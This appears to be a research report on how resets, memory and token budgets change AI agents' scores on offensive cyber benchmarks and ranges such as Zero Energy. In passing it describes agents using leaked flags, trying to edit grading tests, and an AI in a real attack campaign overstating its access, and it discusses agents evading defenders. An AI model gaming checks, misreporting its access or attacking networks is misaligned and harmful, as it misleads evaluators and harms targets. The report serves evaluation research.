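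The two models were different, so the help presumably came through the target and not from memory of the earlier attempt. Sperisen and colleagues call this a "piggy-back" attack and warn that if a company only partly repairs a system after an intrusion, a later agent may break in faster and more cheaply than benchmarks suggest, and investigators may find it harder to work out who was responsible.

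This is a single observation, but it supports the claim that a retained foothold is useful and that removing it makes a test understate what a returning attacker could do. A test meant to represent an attacker who already has a foothold should include one. But if a tester counted the second model's success as an ordinary solve from the starting state, that model would get credit for the first one's work, and its score would overstate what it can do from nothing.

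### Incomplete resets

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) includes a checklist that tells testers to clear all old data and state before a new task, but it is harder to confirm that they have done so. Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed the public documents for ten agent tests, including Cybench. The documents for eight tests stated explicitly what the testers reset or deliberately kept, but only three tests had explicit evidence that one run could not affect another. Cybench's documents described a reset but gave only partial evidence of this separation. The testers may have safeguards that they haven't described, and only one reviewer judged the documents.

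A reset can also happen before a change from the previous run has finished. Casheekar and Tangirala built a small demonstration in which one run asked a service to change a stored value and the service did so after a short delay. When the next run used the same service, the late change altered its result in all 150 pairs of runs with a delay. The problem disappeared when each run had its own storage, or when the tester waited for the pending change to finish before restoring the value and checking it. The late change made the second run fail, so an incomplete reset can also lower a score. The researchers chose the delays and the shared service, so the demonstration shows that the problem can happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

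Testers cannot erase some of what agents leave behind. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes test agents finding and using accounts and other material that an earlier agent had left on the public internet.

Other leftovers come from the people who built the test. CAISI, the AI testing centre at the American standards agency NIST, described several in late 2025. In one case, its agents found the flag for a Cybench task in a configuration file, where someone had included it by accident. Even a perfect reset wouldn't remove the flag, because it restores the file every time. CAISI gives this as an example of "solution contamination", in which an agent solves a task using information it wouldn't have in the situation the test is meant to imitate.

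CAISI recommends removing files and git histories that reveal solutions, reading transcripts for successes that don't follow the intended route, and protecting the files used for scoring. In SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, the scoring system restores the original tests before it grades the agent's work. Several models tried editing those tests, but it never helped them.

Successful cheating was relatively rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, so leaks like these may not have changed its scores much. But even a rare leak can raise pass@k a lot, because only one of many attempts has to find the leaked answer.

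### Wrong and outdated lessons

Memory carried between attempts helps an attacker less if the agent records things that aren't true. Irregular's *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* describes a real attack campaign in which an AI model regularly claimed access it didn't have or treated public information as an important discovery. People had to check whether the stolen credentials worked, which slowed the campaign. If such a model kept unchecked notes, its next attempt could rely on access it never had.

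In the 20-route example, an error of this kind can cancel the whole advantage of memory. Suppose the agent with memory has a 10% chance of making a mistake, such as mistyping a command, when it tests the working route, and then crosses that route off as a dead end. It still does better over ten attempts, with a 45% chance of success against 37% for an agent without memory. But after 20 attempts it has crossed off every route, and its chance of success stays at 90% unless it retries some of them. The agent without memory makes the same mistakes but eventually returns to the right route, so it catches up after about 50 attempts and then overtakes.

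What an attacker learns can also become outdated if a company changes its passwords or patches the weakness the attacker found. This can't happen in a test that restores the environment but lets the agent keep its notes, because the target always returns to the state the notes describe. Such a test could therefore overstate how much memory helps against a live target.

Even correct information is useful only if the agent acts on it. In *Big Enough to Break Out*, Lovelace, Berryman and colleagues (2026) gave two versions of PentestGPT, an AI system that tests security by breaking in, a record of the parts of the target they had already examined. Neither version achieved more with it. The newer one, running Claude Opus 4.8, broke into all three practice machines with or without the record. The older one, running the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, was given the record only on the easiest machine,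 where its average reasoning time per step nearly tripled, from 99 to 287 seconds. In an early trial with the newer system, the part of the agent that carries out commands spent so many turns looking things up that it ran out of turns one step short of full control. The researchers then stopped giving that part access to the record.

They also examined three failed attempts by the older version, all without the added record. One agent kept redoing analysis as if it had forgotten the results, which notes might have prevented. But in all three cases the transcript already contained findings that suggested how to proceed. One agent found a file whose name was the password it needed, but tried the file's contents instead and then spent about ten rounds guessing passwords.

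These results are a reason to doubt that more memory always helps, but they are weak evidence about resets. Each condition had at most five trials, and the newer system never lost track of its earlier findings on the three practice machines, so the notes had nothing to restore. The notes also started empty in every trial. To measure how much a memory wipe hurts an agent's performance, an experiment has to let the agent keep what it learned from one attempt to the next.

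## How much do agents gain from remembering failed attempts?

An agent that fails a task may succeed on the next try even if it remembers nothing. The gain from memory is therefore only the improvement over a plain retry, meaning a new attempt with the original prompt, a reset environment and no memory of earlier attempts.

Plain retries can recover many failures. *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol eight times on each task from four of the simulated websites in WebArena, a test of web agents. Single attempts succeeded 64.3% of the time on average, while at least one of the eight succeeded on 73.6% of tasks. The paper proposes that any method of learning from experience should have to beat plain retries. Many experiments with memory leave out this comparison. Others let the agent carry lessons from one task to a different one, rather than return to a task it has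 failed.

### Rewriting the instructions after each failure

Wei and colleagues compared plain retries with their method of rewriting the agent's instructions after each failure. The model read the transcript, its own earlier advice and the reason the attempt had ended. It then wrote an explanation of up to 100 words, one concrete thing to stop doing and one to three things to try. It also had to keep anything useful from its earlier advice. The model got no hints about the solution, so it could learn only from its own failures.

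The test ran Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, on 36 tasks from InterCode CTF, a set of puzzles from a competition for high school students. Single attempts succeeded 58% of the time on average. Eight hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, cost less than $36 and raised the score to at least 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%. The same budget would cover up to 33 plain attempts at each task or up to 15 with rewritten instructions, and the rewritten instructions gave the better result.

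The 40% gain compares one attempt without memory to up to 15 attempts with it, so it reflects both memory and the extra attempts. Retrying without memory also raised the score considerably, so memory added only the smaller difference between retrying with it and retrying without it.

The tasks were also easy, and the model is weak by today's standards. It often got stuck repeating one command, which advice on what to stop doing could help with, so a stronger model might gain less. With only 36 tasks, each one changes the score by almost three percentage points, and the error bars cover variation between attempts but not the choice of tasks.

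### Security tasks with stronger models

*CyberGym-E2E* (2026) reports a similar experiment on security tasks with more capable models, including Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. After a failed first attempt, the agent started afresh with targeted feedback and a summary of what it had done. Success rates rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. The researchers think the fresh start also helps, because the agent escapes cycles of repeated actions but keeps the main lessons.

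They attribute the gain to the feedback rather than luck on the second try, since the great majority of tasks that fail once fail again without guidance. But an attacker's own notes may be less useful than targeted feedback, so this result could overstate how much an agent gains from remembering its failures without help.

Other security experiments test memory as one part of a larger system. *Co-RedTeam* (2026) removes long-term memory and other components, one at a time, from a system that runs on Google's Gemini models. It attributes the system's performance to the combination of planning, execution, checking, critique and memory rather than to any single part. *CyberEvolver* (2026) describes an agent that revises itself while working on a task. Removing one component, called layered mutation, lowered the share of tasks solved from 37.5% to 27.5%.

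These results suggest that learning during a task can help on security problems, but none of them clearly shows how much a current frontier model gains from having its own notes when it retries a failed attack.

### Retrying 181 failed repairs

*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a more carefully controlled comparison in software repair, using 75 real bugs from 12 Python projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini made six separate attempts at each bug, with at most eight responses per attempt. An attempt succeeded if the tests that reveal the bug then passed. Of 449 usable attempts, 181 failed.

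Each failure then got five separate retries, all starting from the original code. One was a plain retry, and the other four gave the agent different kinds of memory.

| Kind of retry | What the agent received | Failures fixed | Difference from a plain retry, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Nothing | 29.8% | – |
| Transcript | A shortened record of the failed attempt and its test output | 39.2% | +9.4 (−0.5 to +18.9) |
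| Lesson | The model's own notes on the cause and what to do next | 37.2% | +7.2 (−2.3 to +17.4) |
| Test digest | An automatic list of failing tests, error messages and edited files | 35.4% | +5.5 (−1.2 to +12.8) |
| Lesson and digest | Both of these | 39.8% | +9.9 (+1.5 to +19.1) |

Every kind of memory did better than a plain retry, but none of the differences was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for four comparisons. The intervals run from slight harm to a gain of about 19 points, so the experiment can't distinguish a modest benefit from none. The lesson did no better than the transcript it summarised, although writing it took an extra call to the model.

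An improvement in the retry success rate also raises the chance of success within two attempts by a smaller amount, because most first attempts succeed and need no retry. The agent succeeded within two attempts 72% of the time with a plain retry and 76% of the time when the retry included the transcript. The transcript therefore raised the retry success rate by nine points but the two-attempt score by only about four.

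The experiment also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. Because of technical interruptions, the first 46 bugs finished before the others. On those, the transcript appeared to raise the success rate by 18.6 points, a statistically significant result. On the other 29 bugs in the planned set, the transcript lowered the success rate by 5.9 points.

They repeated part of the experiment with the larger GPT-5.4, which failed less often, leaving 85 failures to retry. Plain retries fixed 43.5% of these. Adding the transcript raised that rate by 10.6 percentage points and adding the lesson raised it by 7.1, but the uncertainty was about 19 points in either direction. These estimates are close to those for the smaller model, but they come from the same 75 bugs, so they provide little evidence about whether the pattern holds for other bugs.

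### A reminder of failure or a record of it?

Every kind of memory in the experiment began with a notice that the previous attempt had failed and the code was back in its original state. The notice alone might have made the agent more careful. To test this, Ye and colleagues retried the failures with only the notice, and also ran new plain retries and new retries with the transcript or lesson.

| Model | Plain retry | Notice only | Lesson | Transcript |
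|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini (156 failures) | 28% | 31% | 37% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 (85 failures) | 48% | 41% | 47% | 58% |

The notice had no significant effect on either model. With the smaller model, the transcript fixed 12.2 percentage points more of the failures than the notice did, a significant difference. The gap was 16.5 points with the larger model but was not significant. This is some evidence that the record itself helps, although an infrastructure problem cut short the smaller model's run.

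The transcript seems to have helped mainly by making the agent more likely to edit the program's source files, which is less impressive than the scores suggest. In 31% of retries without the transcript, the agent never changed any of these files, either because it declared the job done or because it ran out of responses. With the transcript, this happened in 14% of retries. When the agent did edit something, it nearly always edited a file that the real fix had changed, with or without the transcript. Among the retries that edited such a file, 44% succeeded without the transcript and 46% succeeded with it.

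Memory seems mainly to have made the agent more likely to try a repair, while the repairs were hardly better. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the results, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, part of the benefit could disappear when agents have more than eight responses and less reason to stop before changing anything. Fewer of the larger model's plain retries ended without an edit, which left less room for memory to help.

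### Broken tests and extra cost

A retry could pass the tests for the bug and still break something else. Ye and colleagues ran the smaller model's successful repairs through each project's full set of tests. Of the repairs from plain retries, 3 of 54 failed a test that the real fix passes, compared with 11 of 71 from retries with the transcript and 16 of 72 from retries with both the lesson and the digest.

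If only repairs that pass every test count, the transcript's advantage shrinks from 9.4 points to 5.0 and the combined memory's from 9.9 to 2.8, while the lesson's stays at 7.2. This may be because an agent that has seen its last repair fail certain tests writes the next one to pass those tests in particular. Some of the broken tests checked only formatting or speed, and the pattern is weaker without them. The problem matters less in a CTF, where finding the flag is the whole goal.

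Memory also costs money, so an agent without it can afford more attempts. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026), which compares independent attempts with agent runs on competitive programming problems, gives a simple way to take this into account. If each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a budget B pays for B/c attempts, and they all fail with probability

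(1 − p)^(B/c).

The best choice is therefore the one with the lowest value of ln(1 − p)/c, and not necessarily the one with the highest p.

In the repair experiment, a plain retry cost about 2.1 cents, a retry with the transcript 2.5 cents and a retry with a lesson 3 cents. About 12 cents would pay for six plain retries, five with the transcript or four with a lesson. If retries were independent, the chances of at least one success would be 88%, 92% and 84%, respectively. The real chances are lower because the agent fails on some bugs every time, but the example shows that a lesson can raise the success rate of each retry and still be a poor use of a fixed budget.

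This calculation applies to an attacker working on a copy of the target. On a live target that allows only a few tries, an extra cent spent on a lesson wouldn't matter.

### Failures that memory doesn't fix

Whether a retry succeeded depended much more on which failure the agent was retrying than on whether it had memory. If all the failures had been equally hard and the retries independent, about 19 of the 181 would have remained unfixed under all five conditions and only one would have been fixed on every retry. The actual counts were 63 and 17. Memory could make a difference only for the other 101 failures, though more attempts might have fixed some of the 63.

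*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. In a game called Bolt Unscrew, the player releases boards by moving their screws into free holes. Moving a screw without releasing a board uses up a hole. Once no holes are free, the level is lost, but the game doesn't indicate this.

The researchers took 24 failures by GPT-5.6 Sol and restarted each level three times, once with the agent's memory wiped, once with the full history, and once with the agent's own summary of the failure. None of these 72 retries completed the level, nor did any of 54 further retries with Sol and two related models.

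Memory often changed the first move, but 79% of the retries still ended in exactly the same dead end as the original failure. Agents with the full history reached that dead end at least as often as agents without it. The summaries didn't help because all 24 attributed the failure to problems such as clicks that hadn't registered or information the agent hadn't seen. None mentioned that the free holes had run out, and 15 recommended continuing with the failed plan.

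The plain retries never succeeded either, so these levels may have been too hard for a small benefit from memory to show. But the repeated dead ends suggest that the agents hadn't understood their mistakes, since they should otherwise at least have failed differently.

Telling the agents they had lost wasn't enough either. In a related test, the researchers left Sol at 24 dead ends. Without a hint, it recovered in 8 cases, usually by restarting. With a one-sentence hint that the board needed recovery, it recovered in 23 but never went on to complete the level.

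Newer models do better, though they can still be slow to learn from a failure. On one hard level, a human player and GPT-6 Astra both began by filling the holes without releasing a board. The human changed the opening moves and cleared the level on the third attempt. Astra, which could also write and run code, reached the same kind of dead end in its first five attempts and succeeded on the eighth.

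### Records that lead to a different plan

A correct diagnosis can make a failure much more useful. Wang (2026) tested this in *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 38 scientific programming tasks. After a failure, a separate agent examined the code and its output, then wrote a short record of what went wrong, how widely the problem applied and what to try instead.

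In one task, the agent had to predict one person's brain signals from another's. It trained a neural network in each of its first three attempts and ran out of time each time, even though it could see the earlier code and error messages and kept adjusting the network's size and settings. In the record, the three attempts were classed as the same mistake because any network of this kind would be too slow on the available processor. The record included a recommendation to use a simple linear regression instead, and the next attempt passed.

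First attempts and plain retries each passed 12 of the 38 tasks (31.6%). With one failure record, agents passed 14 (36.8%), an increase that could easily be chance.

Agents that saw the raw results of earlier failures for up to three rounds passed 17 tasks, and agents with a record of three failed rounds passed 18. Both groups scored higher than agents given a plain retry, but they also had more attempts. Without a comparison that allowed three or four plain attempts, it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from memory.

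Repeating an earlier success can be more valuable than explaining a failure. In *Actions Should Earn Their Credit* (Sun, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 played the same text adventures dozens of times, restarting the game on each attempt but keeping some form of memory. The main comparison doesn't include retries without memory, so it shows how much the way an agent uses memory matters, but not how much memory itself adds.

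Agents played a game called Detective with 50 attempts of up to 50 steps each. Over the last four attempts, agents that kept written criticism of their own failures averaged 17.5 points, while those that kept full transcripts averaged 90. The researchers' own method reached 340. Transcripts did at least as well as self-criticism in all five games tested and at all three budgets, which fits the finding in software repair that a lesson was no better than the transcript it came from.

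The researchers' method favors actions that led to higher scores than the agent had already reached repeatedly. It also saves a successful sequence of actions and repeats it in the last four attempts for as long as the game's situation matches the saved one. With 50 attempts, it matched its best score in each of the last four attempts at all five games. In one smaller test, its average fell from 20.8 to 12.0 when it didn't replay the saved sequence.

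The scoring favours such a method because it measures the agent's performance at the end. An attacker needs to succeed only once, so a method that reaches a high score and then loses it could be just as dangerous.

*SWE-Replay* (2026) applies a related idea to software bugs by reusing steps from earlier attempts instead of always starting over. On SWE-bench Verified, it fixed more bugs than plain retries while reducing computing costs by up to 17.4%. This result supports the view that saving partial progress can help more than describing what went wrong.

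### Lessons from other tasks

Agents can also use what they learned on one task on another. This is closer to an attacker's general experience than to memory of a particular target, and the results depend heavily on the method and the model.

Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a sequence of 450 software tasks and tested two existing systems that keep adding to a store of lessons. Both helped at first, but as the stores grew, the agent performed worse than one with no memory, both on the first 50 tasks of the sequence and on 50 tasks outside it. The researchers suggest that new entries may have crowded out useful ones, and that the agent may have kept retrieving wrong lessons.

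Their system, Hippo, compares eight attempts at each task, merges lessons that overlap and adds conditions saying when each one applies. After 400 tasks, it had kept 83 entries, while the other two systems had 270 and 665. It succeeded on 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones, more than 20 points above either of the other systems. A version of Hippo that only added entries did 14 to 16 points worse, so maintaining the entries seems to have mattered. The researchers were testing their own method, on one sequence of tasks with one model.

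Hippo also did well on four WebArena websites. A single attempt with its memory succeeded about 72% of the time, nearly matching the 73.6% of tasks solved at least once in eight attempts without memory. Good memory can therefore replace many retries, although building this memory took eight attempts at each task Hippo learned from.

The benefit also varies between models. In *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) tested IBM's memory system on 168 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and online shopping. Each model used lessons from its own earlier work on other tasks. When the models were given all their lessons, DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 79.8% to 89.3% and GPT-5.5 from 92.3% to 95.2%, but GLM-5 did not improve.

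A weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, rose from 39.9% to 51.2% when given all 199 of its lessons, and to 55.4% when given only about 29 selected ones. But DeepSeek gained only 2.9 points from a summary of 12 rules, because most of the value was in specific lessons that had come up only once.

When the researchers reran the same DeepSeek configuration, about 32 of the 168 tasks switched between success and failure, while the total barely changed. They treat differences of fewer than about five tasks as noise, which makes GPT-5.5's gain borderline. Most lessons also came from completed tasks rather than failed ones, including 228 of DeepSeek's 290 original lessons.

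A lesson can be wrong even if many attempts support it. One lesson was to keep reading pages of results until a page held fewer items than the limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the default was 5, so it stopped after the first page and failed a task it had previously passed. The researchers had to correct the lesson by hand.

### What decides whether memory helps

Estimates of the gain from remembering one failed attempt at the same task are fairly consistent. Success rates rose by 5.5 to 9.9 percentage points in the main software repair experiment, about 5 in scientific programming and 5 to 7 on security tasks. Each figure is weak evidence by itself, because the first was not statistically significant, the second rests on two tasks and the third includes targeted feedback. Together they make a small average benefit more likely than none. Ye and colleagues estimate that confirming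 a seven-point gain would take 106 to 210 bugs that agents sometimes fail to fix, but their main experiment had 52.

The gain can vary widely between tasks, and memory helps most when a failure reveals a specific fact that the agent can use next time. In one WebArena task, the agent had to add people to a software project, but a link labelled as an invitation led only to documentation. After eight attempts, one of them successful, Hippo recorded this and described the correct procedure. The agent then succeeded in all eight attempts at each of four similar tasks, which it had always failed without memory. In the lost Bolt Unscrew puzzles, by contrast, nothing on the screen showed why the agent had failed, and it guessed wrong.

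Agents also seem to gain more from memory when they have succeeded at least once. Song and colleagues grouped memories by how often the attempts behind them had succeeded. Memories from tasks where most attempts had succeeded raised success rates on later tasks by 23 points, compared with 13 points where most had failed and only 3.3 where all had failed. The memories were carried from one task to another, so these figures may not apply to repeated attacks on one target. They do suggest that an intruder who has got partway in and can see which steps worked would gain more from keeping notes than one whose every approach has failed for unknown reasons.

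## Does one long run make up for memory lost between runs?

Nothing resets during an attempt, so an agent can also learn within one. Given enough time, it can explore a network, fail, work out what went wrong and try something else. A long run is therefore similar to a persistent attacker's campaign against a live target, except that in most tests nobody defends the target.

Suppose each try at a stage of the five-stage attack from earlier still succeeds half the time, but the agent can now retry a failed stage without starting over. It then needs ten tries on average to get through all five stages, compared with 62 if every failure sends it back to the start. The chance of finishing also depends heavily on how a tester divides up the tries. One run of 20 tries finishes 99% of the time. With two separate runs of ten tries, the chance that at least one finishes is 86%. With four runs of five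 tries, it is only 12%, because a run of five finishes only if every try succeeds.

These figures depend on the agent remembering what it has done throughout the run and never getting stuck. Real agents can forget what they have done, and they can get stuck.

### Running past the context limit

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the record of a long attack soon exceeds it. The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of the record with a summary so that the agent can keep working.

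Compaction therefore wipes part of the agent's memory in the middle of an attempt. If the summary leaves out a password, the agent has to find it again, and if the summary includes a wrong conclusion, the agent may keep relying on it. But compaction doesn't change the target or the agent's own machine, so the agent can reread its files or check whether a login still works. A full reset would remove both the files and the login.

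Forgetting within a run was common in slightly older systems. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 failed attempts by five attack agents. In 18% of the failures, the agent lost track of something it had already found, such as credentials from its reconnaissance. In another 16%, it committed too early to one line of attack. In 12%, it kept gathering information without using it, and in another 12%, it completed individual stages but couldn't join them into an attack. Most of the remaining failures came from missing tools, badly formed commands or gaps in knowledge, which better tools and documentation can fix.

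Better tools fixed a smaller share of failures when attacks were longer. They resolved 68% of failures on web tasks of one to three steps, but on a network of five machines, where an attack took five to ten steps, 79% of failures persisted whatever tools the agent had. A longer run would often have given those agents more time to lose track of what they were doing. However, they ran on GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4, and more recent models have proved better at using extra time.

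### Budgets 10 to 50 times larger

Testers limit the number of steps, tokens, hours or dollars an agent can use, mainly to keep tests affordable. For a long time these limits hardly affected scores, because many models stopped making progress well before reaching them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released around November 2025.

AISI and Irregular each tested older and newer models on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, both with some form of compaction. The newer models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical ones, and older models benefited less. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

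Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to AISI's success rates. If going from 10 million to 20 million tokens adds five points, for example, the next five points take another 20 million tokens and the five after that take another 40 million. Even so, with the 50-million-token limit, a run cost AISI about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Evaluations become expensive when they run many tasks several times each.

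The study had too few runs to measure success rates precisely, and it couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from the harness's. It covered only cyber tasks, and AISI mentions METR results suggesting that some software engineering tasks may not benefit in the same way.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Its six longest tasks would each take a human expert more than eight hours. With the limit, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt. When AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved all six on every attempt. A tester who saw only the limited runs could have blamed the failures on a lack of skill, or on the memory wipe between attempts, when the agent mostly needed more tokens.

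### More tokens or more attempts?

A tester or attacker with 50 million tokens could split them among many short attempts instead of using them on one long run, and it isn't obvious which is better. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The larger budget is enough for 25 of the short attempts. If each had a 5% chance of success on the same task, at least one would succeed 72% of the time (1 − 0.95^25), well above 30%.

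But the 5% may be an average that includes tasks the model never solves, as can happen with pass@k. In that case, 25 short attempts might still solve only 5% of the tasks, and the long run would solve six times as many.

For a single task, there is a simple condition. Let p(B) be the chance of success with a budget of B tokens. Two independent attempts with B tokens each beat one attempt with 2B tokens if

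p(B) × (1 − p(B)) > p(2B) − p(B).

The right-hand side is the gain from doubling the budget. If doubling adds five percentage points, two attempts are better when p(B) is above about 5.3%. If p(B) is zero because the task can't be done in that much text, only a longer run can help.

The 8% of tasks that AISI's models solved late probably include some of this kind. If no run solved a task within 10 million tokens, then several short attempts at it had, in effect, failed. With five runs per task, for example, that would be five failures, although an agent with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would also fail all five about a third of the time. A direct comparison would test one 50-million-token run against five separate 10-million-token runs on the same tasks, preferably with a third condition in which the five short runs share notes.

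### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's ranges are a harder test of long runs because an agent has to build on its own progress over many steps. AISI estimates that the range "The Last Ones" would take a person 20 hours. AISI reports that when Claude Mythos Preview first completed the range, it did so in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten attempts, so the seven unfinished attempts averaged about 18.

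After a reset at that point, the agent has to redo those 18 steps before it can learn anything about the step where it stopped. With a larger budget, it might be able to continue from where it was. AISI's results suggest that this would have helped, since the model was still making progress when it reached the limit.

AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and that GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between 3 and 6 could easily be chance. The improvement was clearer on Cooling Tower, a range built around the systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of that range and never completed it, whereas the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

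Both versions had about the same budget, so any improvement between them comes from a better model. The number of completed steps kept rising with the tokens spent, most of all for recent models, which is evidence that the length of a run itself matters. In both ranges, the agent started with access to the network.

### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, which simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit an attack path that nobody planted, in a network whose design had gone through threat modelling and a security review (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). AISI spent five months building and securing the range.

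GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it, although AISI thinks it might have with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median solve took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

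The five hours in that title refer to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If AISI had stopped every run after five hours, the model's pass@12 would have been zero, lower than its success rate on a single run of ordinary length.

AISI's account of the models' success also fits the idea that they learned as they went. Both Astra models treated the range as an open research problem. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its ranges before. A failed experiment helps an agent only if it remembers the result. But AISI's account doesn't measure how much of the models' success depended on learning from failure. Deng and colleagues had judged novel exploitation that needs creative reasoning to be beyond the models they tested, so this part of their assessment is already out of date.

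The models succeeded in all twelve completed runs, so wiping their memory between runs couldn't have lowered their scores. The true success rate could still be as low as about 74%, at the usual 95% confidence level, but carried memory has little room to improve the scores. It could still save time, since an agent with notes from one successful run could presumably repeat it in well under 15 hours.

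### What the models faced in Zero Energy

Several conditions limit how far the result applies to a real company. One is that AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse or limit help with hacking, so the runs don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. This matters little for the question of resets, because the safeguards would affect short and long runs alike.

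The lack of human defenders matters more. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the range had automated security controls but no security team watching and responding. AISI therefore can't say whether the models would have avoided detection or kept their access on a live network. Fifteen hours of experiments probably include many failures, and nobody was there to throw the agent out after any of them. A long run without human defenders therefore lets an agent keep retrying after failures, much as resets do.

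Suppose a security team had a 5% chance of finding and removing the intruder in each hour. An attack that takes 15.4 hours would escape interruption about 45% of the time, and one that takes 42.6 hours only about 11% of the time. The two Astra models have nearly the same score on Zero Energy, but against such a team the faster one would be around four times as likely to finish. The 5% is made up, and a real team's chances would depend on what the agent did as well as how long it took. A careful agent could also go slowly to stay hidden.

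A configuration mistake also made the starting point easier than AISI intended by giving the models too much access to internal systems. The models had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started inside the network, like an attacker who already had a foothold. The runs therefore provide little evidence about breaking in from outside, where a real attacker might need many attempts. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

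Other conditions made the task harder or had mixed effects. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look up published exploits or download tools. The network was smaller than most corporate ones and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways to break in. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the results as a minimum for what the models can do.

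### When a fresh start is better

More time doesn't always help an agent. The agent may repeat the same command, pursue an idea that can't work, or damage something it needs. Restarting is then a better use of the remaining budget, if the next run is likely to go differently.

Computer scientists studied this problem long before there were AI agents. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, considered programs that always give a correct answer when they finish but take an unpredictable amount of time. If someone stops each run after a time limit t and starts again from scratch, the average total time to a success is

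average time spent per run ÷ chance that a run finishes within t.

Suppose half of all runs finish after exactly one hour and the other half never finish. With a one-hour limit, every run takes an hour and half succeed, so a success takes two hours on average. With a two-hour limit, successful runs still take one hour but unsuccessful ones take two, so the average run takes 1.5 hours and a success takes three. With a ten-hour limit, a success takes 11 hours on average, and with no limit there is a 50% chance of waiting forever. But if the limit is even slightly too short, such as 59 minutes, no run will ever finish.

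Luby and colleagues proved that if you know how the running times vary, the best strategy is one fixed limit for every run (which may mean no limit at all). If you don't know, they recommend a sequence of limits that begins 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8. Each pair of runs of the same length is followed by one twice as long. Most runs are short, with an occasional long one in case the task needs it. In the example, with one hour as the unit, this sequence takes about 2.2 hours on average, close to the best possible two. The ratio between those times can be larger in harder cases, but it grows only with the logarithm of the best possible time.

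The same formula gives the expected cost per success, with money in place of time. AISI and Irregular plotted that cost against the budget per run for some of their difficult tasks and found that it first fell and then rose. With a very small budget, hardly any runs succeed, so each success is expensive. With a very large one, much of the extra money goes to runs that will never succeed. The budget at the lowest point of the curve is the best point at which to abandon a run and start again, provided that new runs are independent and a restart costs nothing.

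AISI suggests that a run may no longer be worth continuing because the agent has made a fatal error, followed a fruitless path or met a problem it can't solve at all. Resetting the environment undoes the fatal error, and wiping the memory can free the agent from the fruitless path. Neither helps with a problem the model can't solve, so the cost per success keeps rising however the tester divides the budget.

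An agent may also be able to abandon a bad idea without forgetting everything else. Deng and colleagues think that many long attacks fail because agents can't judge whether a path will take three more steps or thirty. They built an agent that estimates the remaining steps, the strength of its evidence, how full its context window is and how often its approach has worked before. It then drops paths that look too hard. They report that the rate of planning and memory failures fell from 58% to 27% when they added this kind of assessment to existing agents. A good enough agent of this type would need outside restarts mainly when it had broken something in the environment.

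Zero Energy shows the danger of restarting too readily. Stopping GPT-6.2 Astra at its median time of 15.4 hours would have ended about half of the runs that went on to succeed. An agent that looks stuck after ten hours may already have gathered most of the information it needs.

### What the memory wipe still costs

An agent that can usually finish within one attempt loses very little when its memory is wiped, because it has already used what it learned from its failures. The Astra models are roughly in this position on Zero Energy. An agent loses the most when it learns a lot but runs out of budget before it can succeed, as Mythos Preview may have done in its seven unfinished attempts at "The Last Ones". Some of the harm that seems to come from resets therefore comes from short attempts, and a tester can reduce it by raising the budget for each attempt.

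Raising the limit won't help once an agent has made a mistake it can't undo. In the lost Bolt Unscrew puzzles, for instance, the agent could have kept moving screws forever without clearing the level. It needed to restart the level with a correct idea of what had gone wrong, and a standard test provides only the restart.

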